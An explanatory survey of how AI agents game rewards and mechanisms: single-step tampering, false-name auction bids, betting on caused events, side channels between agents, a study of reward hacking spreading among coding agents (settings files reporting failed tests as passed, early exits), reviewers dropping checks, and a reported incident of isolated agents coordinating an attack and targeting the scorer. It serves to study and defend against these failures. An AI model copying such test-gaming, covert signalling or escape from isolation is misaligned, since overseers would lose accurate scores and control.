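MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. An agent can still be rewarded for an action that rewrites the score or for persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move baffled top players before they recognized it as brilliant, and an overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it. Because of this drawback, the researchers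 advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended studying it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

### Other agents' reward functions

These methods concern a single agent, and a second agent adds new paths to the diagram. Suppose A and B share the gridworld, each with its own reward parameters and switches. B earns a point for every diamond in the goal area, whoever brings it, while A's parameters favour rocks. B can then gain by stepping on A's switches:

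$$\text{B's action} \to \text{A's parameters} \to \text{A's action} \to \text{state} \to \text{B's reward}$$

This path runs through an action other than B's own, so the exception for better information does not apply. Having B judge outcomes by its current reward function does not help either, because B's parameters stay the same and give full credit for the diamonds that A now brings. The operator can leave A's parameters out of B's write set, or score B only on diamonds that B brings itself.

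The remedy for B's own parameters can also fail, because it assumes that these parameters affect only how the state is scored and not the state itself. Everitt and colleagues mention environments where this is false because agents can read each other's code and make agreements based on it. If A unlocks a door only for agents whose parameters give them no reward for blocking it, B can open the door by changing its own parameters. The extra diamonds behind the door count under B's current reward function, so B again has a reason to change its parameters, though in this case the change might even be good for everyone.

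Decoupled approval has a similar weakness. If A can see which of B's actions the supervisor is about to rate, A can raise some of B's ratings and lower others. The errors A adds then depend on which action is being rated, so they no longer cancel out.

### Which failures each approach leaves open

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The detector experiment only partly supports this prediction, because a detector has to recognize tampering, while a separate machine only has to be unreachable. In the same experiments, the agent with the protected reward channel had the highest true score. When complete isolation is possible, as it was for the first warehouse's ledger, there is little reason not to use it.

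Restrictions are also easier to check than incentives. An operator can try to write to the ledger from B's account and see whether the write fails, without knowing anything about how B works. Checking an incentive requires knowing what the training optimizes, which can be hard to tell. Uesato and colleagues found that the Q-learning version of their method needs a correction because it updates its estimates for some actions more often than for others. Without the correction, the agent can end up tampering even though the feedback is the same. In the apple task, leaving it out raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes.

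Even a correct objective does not guarantee how the trained model will behave. A diagram describes what training rewards, but the model may have learned something else earlier. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model which has acquired a character of its own may pursue multi-step cheating that its current training does not encourage. Anthropic's experiment with increasingly blatant cheating gives a small example, since the model sometimes rewrote its reward without having trained on that trick. If habits spread between tasks like this, a designer would also have to remove the incentive for milder cheating in earlier training. The protection a locked scorer gives does not depend on where the habit came from.

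The case for changing incentives is strongest where isolation is impossible, such as when an agent writes its own tests or has to persuade the person who rates it. The operator can then combine the two approaches, using a one-step objective to remove the gain from long schemes and restricting what any single action can change. The agent could still mislead the overseer with a single permitted action, such as a convincing but false report.

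## Acting outside the rules of an auction, market or prediction contest

Economists try to remove the reason for cheating by looking for rules under which every participant does best by telling the truth. They can often prove that a set of rules has this property, but the proofs assume that participants take only the actions the rules provide for. Some easy ways of cheating an auction or a market break that assumption.

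In economics, a mechanism consists of permitted messages and a function. Each participant $i$ has a set $M_i$ of messages it may send, such as bids or votes. The function $g$ turns everyone's messages into an outcome, such as who gets which item and what each bidder pays. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, call a mechanism *strategy-proof* if no participant ever gains by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others report:

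$$u_i(g(t_i, m_{-i})) \ge u_i(g(m_i, m_{-i})) \quad \text{for all } m_i \in M_i \text{ and all } m_{-i}$$

Here $t_i$ is participant $i$'s truthful message, $m_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's messages, and $u_i$ is how much $i$ gains from an outcome.

The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose A and B bid for a delivery contract that is worth 10 credits to A, and B bids 7. If A bids 10, it wins and pays 7, for a profit of 3. Any other bid above 7 gives the same result, and a bid below 7 loses the contract and the profit. If B had bid 12, A could have won only by paying 12, at a loss of 2.

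This argument covers every message in $M_A$, but not other actions, such as stopping B's bid from arriving, editing the price afterwards, or registering a second time. The economist's definition already contains both restrictions of mechanism sandboxing, because the outcome depends only on the messages and each participant chooses only its own message, but whoever builds the real auction has to enforce them.

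### Bidding under two names

Suppose the warehouse operator auctions two loading bays, east and west. A values each bay at 6 credits and both at 12. B has a long trailer that needs both bays, so it values the pair at 8 and a single bay at nothing. The operator uses a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items. It assigns the items in the way that gives the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value the others receive.

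If A bids under one name, it wins both bays. B would have received 8 without A and receives nothing with A, so A pays 8.

Suppose A registers twice, as A1 and A2. A1 bids 6 for the east bay and A2 bids 6 for the west bay, so together they outbid B, 12 to 8. Without A1, B would win both bays and the total value to bidders other than A1 would be 8. With A1, that total is 6, all of it from A2. A1 therefore pays the difference of 2, and by the same reasoning so does A2. A gets both bays for 4 credits instead of 8 because the auction treats each name as an independent bidder that helped to outbid B.

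*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) introduced examples of this kind. In the case above, only the seller loses, since the bays still go to the bidder who values them most. Conitzer and Yokoo give a worse example, in which the items go to the bidder who values them less. One bidder values a pair of items at $80, and its rival values the pair at $100. The first bidder uses two names, bids $80 for one item under each, and gets both for $40. In another of their examples, a bidder uses a false name to outbid a rival, wins an item under that name and never pays for it, and gets the item it wanted for nothing under its other name.

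Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of several items can both prevent bidders from gaining by using several names and always give the items to whoever values them most. The loading bay example is enough to show why. Suppose an auction always gave the items to whoever valued them most, and bidding truthfully under one name was always a bidder's best strategy.

1. A wants only the east bay, C wants only the west bay, and each values its bay at 6. B still values the pair at 8. A and C must win. A would also win with any bid just above 2, and the auction could not charge a bidder with that true value more than its bid. It therefore cannot charge A more than about 2 either, or A would lower its bid. The same holds for C.
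2. C leaves, and A now values each bay at 6. A could pose as both A and C and pay about 4 in total. If one name is to be best, the auction must charge A at most about 4 for both bays.
3. A values each bay at only 3. B should win, since 8 is more than 6. But A can claim to value each bay at 6, win both and pay about 4 for bays that are worth 6 to it. Lying pays, so no such auction exists.

A gains from using two names because B's trailer needs both bays. If B valued each bay separately at 4, A would pay 8 under one name and 4 + 4 under two, so the second name would gain A nothing. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG auctions are safe from false names when having some items never makes another item more valuable to bidders. But Conitzer and Yokoo point out that sellers often auction items together because some bidders want combinations.

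The seller can change the rules so that false names do not help. The simplest such rule is to sell everything as one lot at the second-highest bid. A1 and A2 would each bid 6 for the lot and lose to B's 8. But if A and C were really two companies that each wanted one bay, B would still win, and the bays would produce a value of 8 instead of 12. Preventing false names does even more harm in voting. With two alternatives, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice follows the votes only when they are unanimous and otherwise flips a coin. An alternative preferred by 100 of 101 voters would win only half the time.

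Checking identities costs less. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a protocol in which the operator collects the bids first and then asks some bidders to prove who they are. If the operator asks A1 and A2, A can answer for only one of them. The operator drops the other, and the remaining bid of 6 loses to B's 8. The operator needs to check only at least two names in any group that would have gained if all its names belonged to one bidder. This effectively limits the write set, since each participant may add only one entry to the list of bidders. People on the internet often refuse to identify themselves, but checking is easier for an operator who issues all the agents' accounts, as long as agents can't open accounts themselves.

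### Betting on an event one can cause

In a prediction market, a participant can follow every rule about messages and still change the event being predicted. Suppose the operator opens a market on whether the warehouse's conveyor belt will break down this week. A share pays 1 credit if the belt breaks down and nothing otherwise. The price is 0.20 credits, which suggests that traders think the chance of a breakdown is about 20%.

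B buys 100 shares for 20 credits. If B cannot affect the conveyor and the price is right, it receives 20 credits on average and breaks even. But B can jam the conveyor at a cost of 30 credits. Its profit is then

$$100 - 20 - 30 = 50$$

The conveyor did break down, so the scorer's result is correct, and moving the scorer to another machine would not help. The operator has to prevent B from changing the conveyor, limit B's stake, or pay for something else.

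Limiting how many shares each trader can hold could remove the incentive to jam the conveyor. Jamming costs 30 credits and raises the average payout of a share by 0.80, so it is profitable only for a trader with more than 37 shares. A limit of 37 shares per trader would make it unprofitable, unless B opened a second account. With 74 shares across the two accounts, B would gain about 59 credits from jamming, or 29 after costs, so the limit also requires an identity check.

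Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, take up the question of what to pay for. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive for actions that harm the principal, here the operator. A simple example shows how a payment rule can do this. Let a forecaster report a probability $r$ that the conveyor will break down, and pay it

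$$100\,(1 - (1-r)^2) \text{ if it breaks down}, \qquad 100\,(1 - r^2) \text{ if it does not}$$

This is a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster who cannot affect the event maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief. If the forecaster also receives a bonus of 100 credits for every week in which the conveyor keeps running, honest reporting is still best, because the bonus does not depend on $r$.

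| Actual chance of a breakdown | Expected pay under the ordinary rule | Expected pay with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 200 |
| 20% | 84 | 164 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary rule pays most when a forecaster is certain whether the conveyor will break down, so a forecaster can gain 16 credits by making sure that it does. With the bonus, the forecaster would lose 64 credits by doing this.

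The drawback is that every forecaster who could jam the conveyor needs its own bonus, so ten forecasters cost up to 1,000 credits in bonuses each week. An ordinary market can instead divide a fixed reward among all of them. Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of $n$ times as much as one that is not principal-aligned. They find a similar overpayment when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters' actions are limited.

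The bonus also covers only bets made with the operator. If B holds 200 shares at 0.20 in someone else's market, jamming the conveyor raises the shares' expected value by 160 credits. After losing 64 in pay and spending 30 on the jam, B is still 66 credits ahead.

A forecaster may not even need to touch the conveyor if the operator acts on its forecasts. Suppose the operator asks how many breakdowns to expect from each of two repair crews, X and Y, and then hires one. Only the forecast about the hired crew can be tested. If B knows X well and expects to earn 90 credits for that forecast, but only 60 for its forecast about Y, B has a reason to make Y look bad. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses a remedy that it credits to Chen and colleagues. The operator picks the crew at random with known probabilities and divides the reward by the probability of the crew it picked.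 If X has a 90% chance, B's reward for X rises to 100 and its reward for Y to 600, and B expects

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 600 = 150$$

With any other probabilities above zero, B still expects 150, so it gains nothing by influencing the probabilities. But the operator must then give every option some chance of being chosen, including bad ones.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that an operator with several forecasters can reward honest forecasts without ever risking the worst options. The forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. With two forecasters, for example, each receives its own score minus the other's. If both are honest and know equally much, both expect zero whichever crew the operator hires. Relative scoring therefore removes the reason to steer the decision here, although it gave B a reason to lock A's door in the earlier example. It would not stop B from secretly jamming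 the conveyor, because B would then know something that its rival does not.

Prediction contests can also reward dishonesty within the rules. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus tournaments, which paid money for the top few places, encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities and withhold information. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 60% chance, and only the best score wins a prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one reports 95% instead, that forecaster wins outright if the event happens, and so expects a 60% chance of taking the whole prize. Locking down the environment would not fix this, because the prize rule creates the incentive.

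### Scoring what agents cannot fake

An operator can make gaming harder by choosing carefully what to measure. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models the problem as a two-move game. One party publishes a rule for classifying people or things, and those being classified then change their measured features, at a cost, to get a better result. The paper defines gaming as any method that gives an unintended advantage without dishonesty or rule-breaking.

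Suppose the operator lets a courier robot use the busiest aisle if it scores at least 5 on a driving test. Access is worth 20 credits to the robot's owner, who can tune the robot for the test without changing how it drives. Each extra point costs 10 credits. An owner will pay for up to 2 points, so a robot with a true score of 3 can get in. The operator can anticipate this and raise the threshold to 7, which keeps out every robot with a true score below 5. In experiments on real data, *Strategic Classification* found that its method, which anticipates gaming, classified more accurately than standard methods even with only a little gaming.

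But the owner of a robot with a true score of 5 now has to spend 20 credits on useless tuning. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) argues that such rules can be needlessly strict because they treat all adaptation as gaming. Some adaptation is real improvement, which the operator should want to encourage. An agent improves by changing a *causal* feature, meaning one that affects the quality the operator cares about. Changing a non-causal feature affects only the measurement.

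For example, suppose the operator's records show that robots with good brakes and fresh paint have few collisions, perhaps because careful owners look after both. If the operator admits any robot with fresh paint, owners will repaint their robots and the number of collisions will stay the same. If it requires good brakes instead, owners will have to repair them. The records alone may not show which feature prevents collisions.

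*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* shows that any method that succeeds in encouraging improvement has to solve a causal problem of this sort, even if its designers don't describe it that way. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that later methods therefore need assumptions about what causes what. Some methods learn the causes by using changes in the published rule as an indirect experiment, but they work only for predicting numbers, not for sorting into classes. The warehouse operator could repaint ten robots and count collisions, but a bank would find it much harder to run a comparable experiment on its borrowers.

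Scoring only the features that agents cannot fake has a cost of its own, because agents neglect whatever the score leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several kinds of quality. It gives each measured kind the weight

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

where $r_i$ is the scorer's weight, $w_i$ is the designer's true weight, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the score drives the agent. For an unmeasured kind, only $(1-\lambda) w_i$ remains. Suppose speed and careful handling matter equally, with $w_i = 1$ for each, but the operator scores only speed, with $r_i = 1$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent gives speed a weight of 1 and handling a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into speed, while the operator would have wanted an even split.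 Dropping an easily faked measure of handling could therefore make handling worse, if the measure was still doing some good.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming a score to damaging the evaluation itself. Such agents would go from sending permitted messages to acting outside the mechanism. Wang and Huang's formal analysis of this conjecture is only partial, and their main result does not depend on it.

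### Markets built for AI agents

The same problems arise in proposals for whole economies of AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies "sandbox economies" by whether they were designed or arose by accident, and by their *permeability*, or how far events inside and outside can affect each other. It expects an accidental and highly permeable economy to emerge unless people act to prevent it. A crash in a sealed sandbox would stay inside, but the paper warns that a permeable one could lead to a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse thought to have been caused by automated trading.

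A completely sealed economy would also have almost no use outside experiments. An agent could negotiate a hotel booking there, but its user would not get a real room. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a partly open version as more practical, with designated channels in and out that the operator monitors and controls. They use the term "leakage problem" for the conflict this creates, since the channels that make the market valuable can also let harm spread outside it.

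| Opening | What it gains | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Information from outside | Agents can price and forecast real events. | Web pages can contain false information or hidden instructions for agents. |
| Agents' messages, code and payments to the outside | Agents can do useful work. | Agents can cause the events they bet on, and fraud can have real victims. |
| Exchange of agent currency for ordinary money | Users can spend what their agents earn. | Financial trouble can spread, and rich users can buy more influence inside. |
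| Entry of new agents | The market gains skills and competition. | One owner can take part under several names. |

An operator can open some of these channels without the others. A market on conveyor breakdowns needs news from the warehouse, but its traders do not need to send commands there. If information could only flow into the market, B could still buy 100 shares but could not jam the conveyor. But people can use the prices only if they leave the market, and an operator who chooses repair crews by those prices gives the traders influence over the warehouse again.

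False names are a problem even in a completely sealed market. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same budget of agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. If each user receives 100 credits, a user who registers twice has 200. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The idea of equal budgets comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted an auction to end with nobody preferring another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Even with honest registration, equal budgets would not make the market fully fair, because more capable agents may bid and negotiate better.

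Several of their other safeguards resemble mechanism sandboxing. Each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools it may use and the data it may see. An append-only ledger records the agents' transactions and decisions. The operator also withholds details of the monitoring from the agents so that they cannot plan around it.

Financial penalties would deter some of the harmful actions that the restrictions don't prevent. Before taking on an important task, an agent would deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose B can gain 50 credits by jamming the conveyor, keeps its winnings if caught, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. The bond would have to exceed 200 credits to make jamming unprofitable on average. The overseer would also need to see what happened to the conveyor,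 which is outside the market. For harm that no bond can cover, Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity looks abnormal.

They also want people to approve agents' outputs before they affect the real world, but warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. If a market produced 10,000 payments an hour and each took a minute to check, the operator would need about 167 people reviewing without a break. If the operator checked only large payments, agents could split them into small ones, much as A split its bid.

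These designs are still proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend building prototypes for narrow uses first. One advantage of a prototype is that a single operator can control every channel. *Virtual Agent Economies* notes that no single participant in a wider economy decides how permeable the market is. A company may keep its own agents away from ordinary bank accounts, but they could still trade with another company's agents that have access to such accounts.

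## What several agents can do that one cannot

An operator cannot tell from an agent's write set what the agent can bring about with help from others. In the warehouse, the operator can check each courier's permissions, find nothing wrong, and still be unprepared for what the couriers do as a group.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose three couriers charge their batteries from one circuit that can carry 10 amps. Each courier chooses its own charging rate, up to its charger's limit of 5 amps. If each draws 3 amps, the total is 9 and everything works. If each draws 4 amps, the total is 12 and the fuse blows. All three couriers then stop, even though each stayed within its limit and changed only its own rate.

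Manheim gives a model of this kind of failure. Agent $i$ controls one quantity $x_i$ and measures its success, $M_i$, by that quantity alone. What the agents actually want, $G$, depends on the total:

$$M_i = x_i, \qquad G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold $T$ is 10 and the constant $a$ is 0. Three agents at 3 each give a goal value of 9. If each goes up to 4, every agent's own measure improves, but the total of 12 exceeds the threshold and the goal value falls to −12.

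The agents in this model share a goal, but each sees only its own quantity, so none of them can tell when to hold back. Manheim compares them to groups that fish in separate regions. Each group sees only its local fish, but the whole population collapses once the combined catch passes a certain level.

A limit for each agent prevents this only if the limits add up to no more than $T$. With three couriers, the safe limit is 10/3 (about 3.3) amps each. A fourth courier lowers it to 2.5, so the operator has to revise everyone's limit whenever a courier joins. Individual limits also waste capacity, because a courier charging alone at night could safely draw 5 amps but would get only 3.3.

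A limit on the total works better. The environment adds up the current charging rates and refuses any change that would take the sum above 10 amps. It has to check and apply each change in one step. Suppose the total is 6 amps and two couriers each ask for 3 more. If the environment checks both requests before applying either, both pass, and the total becomes 12. The running total must also stay outside every courier's write set.

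The operator still has to know that a threshold exists, and Manheim notes that people often discover such constraints only when something breaks. He cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that interacted until an ordinary biology book was listed at tens of millions of dollars. A maximum price would have stopped them, but someone would have had to think of setting one beforehand.

Agents can also waste resources without crossing any threshold. In another of Manheim's models, agents with the same goal bid against each other for a fixed resource. Suppose agents A and B each have 10 credits, divide a day of crane time in proportion to their bids, and spend whatever is left on running the crane. If both bid 1, each gets half a day and keeps 9 credits. If both bid 5, each still gets half a day but keeps only 5 credits. The operator can avoid this waste by allocating the crane time instead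 of letting the agents bid for it.

### A loophole that takes two

Some poor scoring rules are harmless when there is only one agent. Suppose the warehouse is so large that one courier often carries a parcel halfway and another finishes the trip. To reward this, the operator counts a delivery whenever a courier hands a parcel to someone else. A and B can then pass one parcel back and forth without ever taking it to the bay. At one pass a minute, each earns 30 credits an hour.

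Courier A could not do this alone, because it needs another courier to hand the parcel to. Both couriers need permission to hand over parcels, so their write sets are appropriate, and the scorer counts the passes correctly from outside the warehouse. The couriers do not need to agree on a plan, because each pass earns a reward for the courier who makes it, and ordinary training could teach both of them the habit. An operator who tested each courier separately would never see this behavior.

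Crediting each parcel only once, on arrival, would remove the loophole, but it would also remove the reward for carrying a parcel halfway. The operator can keep that reward by paying for progress. Let $d$ be the parcel's distance from the bay in metres, and pay each courier

$$d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

for the stretch it carries. If a parcel starts 40 metres away, A carries it 25 metres and B carries it the last 15, A earns 25 credits and B earns 15. Passing the parcel back and forth on the spot earns nothing. If B carries it back 25 metres so that A can bring it forward again, A gains 25 and B loses 25. The payments for one parcel always add up to its starting distance minus its final distance, however many couriers handle it.

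This rule works only if losses count. If scores cannot fall below zero, B can keep carrying parcels back without penalty while A earns 25 credits each time. The same happens if B is a spare account that A's owner opened and will later abandon, like a false name in an auction. The operator therefore needs to know who owns each account as well as what each courier did.

### Messages through shared variables

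Agents that want to coordinate need a way to communicate, and turning off their chat function may not be enough. Any variable that A can change and B can read can carry messages from A to B. If $R_B$ is the set of variables B can read, there is a direct channel whenever

$$W_A \cap R_B \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose agent A is allowed to lock and unlock a door, and agent B can see whether it is locked. If A sets the lock once a minute, it can send 60 yes-or-no signals an hour. Five signals are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, so A can send 12 letters an hour. This is slow, but enough to pass on a customer's address or tell B when to block an aisle. The lock has become a *side channel*, a route for messages or influence that the designer did not intend.

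The condition above covers only direct channels. If A can write to something a third courier reads, and that courier can write to something B reads, A may reach B through the third courier. The operator therefore has to check chains of such links as well as compare pairs of lists.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Hundreds of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the evaluation's scorer was a main focus of the agents' efforts.

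When agents do not need to share variables, the best solution is to give each agent its own copy. The operator can test the separation by having one agent's account write a random code into everything it can change, then searching for that code in everything another agent's account can read. This test finds shared files and settings, but it can miss messages sent through the timing of actions, such as how long one agent keeps a door busy.

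The couriers have to see one another to avoid collisions, so A can always send a signal by where it parks. The operator can narrow such channels. The door could open automatically for anyone who approaches, which removes the lock from A's write set, and couriers could see only the nearest few metres of the floor. A narrow channel can still do harm if the message is short, because a single signal is enough to tell B to start.

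### Cheating that spreads

Agents can influence one another without any hidden channel, since many systems encourage them to reuse each other's work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a way of cheating can spread through such reuse.

The researchers first created agents that cheat by training small, freely available language models on synthetic documents about how program-testing software works, then using reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The reward depended on a leaky scorer, which ran the tests in the same folder as the agent's files. One source agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, learned to add a settings file that reported failed tests as passed. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, learned to end the test program before it could record a failure.

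Fourteen other models then served as targets. In the simplest experiment, a target received 3, 5 or 10 of the source's solutions to other problems, along with a note that they had passed the automated grader, and then solved a new problem. In a second experiment, source and target worked on the same problems for 12 rounds and recorded their solutions and results in a shared memory. In a third, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language, the target wrote the code, and both revised their work after failed tests.

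Hu and colleagues counted a solution as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky scorer and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 of these cheats by hand and confirmed all of them. The table gives results for the Qwen source. Its first two columns show the percentage of the target's solutions that were cheats, and the last shows the percentage of problems on which the target cheated at least once in up to 16 attempts.

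| Target | Saw ten solutions | Shared a memory | Followed a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

The source model was far weaker than several of the models that copied it. A model that resists one route to cheating may not resist another. Llama 3.3 70B never copied the trick from code, but it used the trick on two-fifths of the problems when given a plan that called for it. With an honest planner, almost none of the target models cheated. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the test results, it cheated at least once in 24.9% of cases.

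These rates do not show that the targets intended to cheat, though the operator gets a false score either way. The Gemma source's trick, a bare command to stop the program, spread much less than the Qwen source's settings file, reaching only 18.6% in Claude Opus 4.7 after ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the settings file looks like a reusable part of the test setup, whereas the command has no obvious connection with the problem. A target may therefore have copied the file because it seemed to belong there.

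#### When the source leaves

Cheating can continue after its original source is gone. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's solutions. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, which the target solved honestly no more than half the time, some chains kept cheating and a few cheated more as they went on.

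The clearest case began with the Gemma source and continued with copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The later copies hid the command inside normal-looking code and justified it in comments, and these justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Qwen3-235B cheated in 15.6% of its solutions after seeing ten example solutions by the original source, and in 87.1% after seeing ten by the sixth copy.

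Hu and colleagues give a condition for growth that resembles the one for an infectious disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples each agent sees, and $\theta_1$ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of those examples is a cheat. The chance that it produces a passing solution when none of the examples is a cheat is $u_0$, assuming that agents never cheat without seeing a cheat. A small share of cheats grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

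Suppose $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$. If the problems are easy and $u_0 = 0.8$, then $\mathcal{R} = 0.625$, and a 1% share of cheats falls to about 0.6% at the next agent. If the problems are hard and $u_0 = 0.2$, then $\mathcal{R} = 2.5$, and the same 1% share rises to about 2.5%. Cheats make up more of what the agent passes on in the second case because it produces fewer honest solutions, not because it is more willing to cheat.

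For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimated $\mathcal{R}$ was 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the copied cheats included justifications and below 1 when they did not. Hu and colleagues also tested mixing honest solutions into the supply of candidates. Cheating died down when honest solutions made up at least about 53% of the candidates, close to the level the formula predicted.

#### Reviewing code and protecting the scorer

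Hu and colleagues tested code review in the set-up where the Qwen source writes the plan. Asking each target to check whether its own code really solved the problem reduced cheating, but most targets still cheated on some problems. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, and several let through none or almost none, but the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when told that the code had passed all the tests.

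Review also affects how cheating spreads, provided that agents see only accepted solutions. If a reviewer accepts a share $a_H$ of the cheats and a share $a_N$ of the other passing solutions, the growth factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R} \cdot \frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

With $\mathcal{R} = 2.5$, a reviewer that accepts 30% of cheats and 90% of other solutions lowers the factor to 0.83, so cheating dies out. A reviewer that accepts only 10% of both leaves it at 2.5. Being equally strict with all solutions therefore doesn't stop the spread, and the reviewer has to distinguish cheats from other solutions.

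A separate scorer should work better against these particular tricks. The stricter scorer in the study ran each solution in a separate process, called it directly on the test inputs, and compared the results with the expected answers. None of the known tricks worked against it. If only solutions that passed this scorer entered the shared pool, the tricks could not spread through it. But some agents wrote the expected test answers directly into their programs, and these programs also passed. That practice could still spread unless the scorer used tests the agents had not seen.

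Choosing between agents by their test results can favor an agent that cheats. Several managing programs gave more problems to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model. In another experiment, a model combined the solutions of four agents, three of them honest, into one. The final solution was a cheat in up to 42.7% of cases when none of the honest agents had passed the leaky tests, but almost never when at least one had.

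The study covers only Python problems and three known tricks, and the researchers deliberately gave the source agents the knowledge they needed to cheat, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary teams of agents would cheat. They are better evidence that testing each agent alone is not enough, because the target agents rarely used these tricks until they saw another agent's work.

### Reviewers that stop checking

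The reviewers in that study had no stake in the result and were not scored on their verdicts. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when two agents review each other over a long period and learn from feedback. It uses an earlier game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each of ten rounds, both agents complete a task, exchange short messages, and accept or reject the other's work. Each then writes a private note that it can read in later rounds.

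Under the rule, an agent may accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log of that work. This is impossible in the main version, because a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the messages can carry only about 1,000. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject every time. But the game gives 10 points for a verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the other agent is right 87% of the time, accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

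The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the rule in the first round and then gradually stopped following it. By the sixth round, every agent had accepted without a log, and both agents did so in 65% of all rounds. In records from the earlier study, 98 of 100 agents using this model wrote a note that relaxed the rule before they first broke it.

The agents do not need to agree on anything for this to happen, though Luo and colleagues call it collusion. The points for a verdict depend on whether the work is correct, not on what the other agent decides, so each agent has its own reason to break the rule. The experiments support this reading. An untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts when its partner was also untrained, and in 69.0% when its partner mostly followed the rule.

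One possible repair is to punish agents for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and a wrong acceptance costs $1 + \lambda$. If the other agent is right with probability $p$, accepting without the log still pays unless

$$\lambda \ge \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}$$

The penalty has to be about 11 at $p = 0.87$ and 36 at $p = 0.95$. It must be larger when the agents are better at their tasks, because a reviewer who never looks is then wrong less often.

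#### Training on evidence

PROVE instead trains an agent on whether it had the evidence for its verdict.

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log always does better by rejecting, however reliable the other agent is. If it has the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check, so it has no reason to reject everything. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by comparing the messages with the original. PROVE also gives each step of an agent's work its own training signal, based on the result that step controls. For example, it rewards a note according to the agent's next verdict, and task-solving steps according to whether the agent's own answer was correct.

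Luo and colleagues trained the model on 192 games of six rounds each, then tested it on ten new sequences of tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks the agents solved correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |

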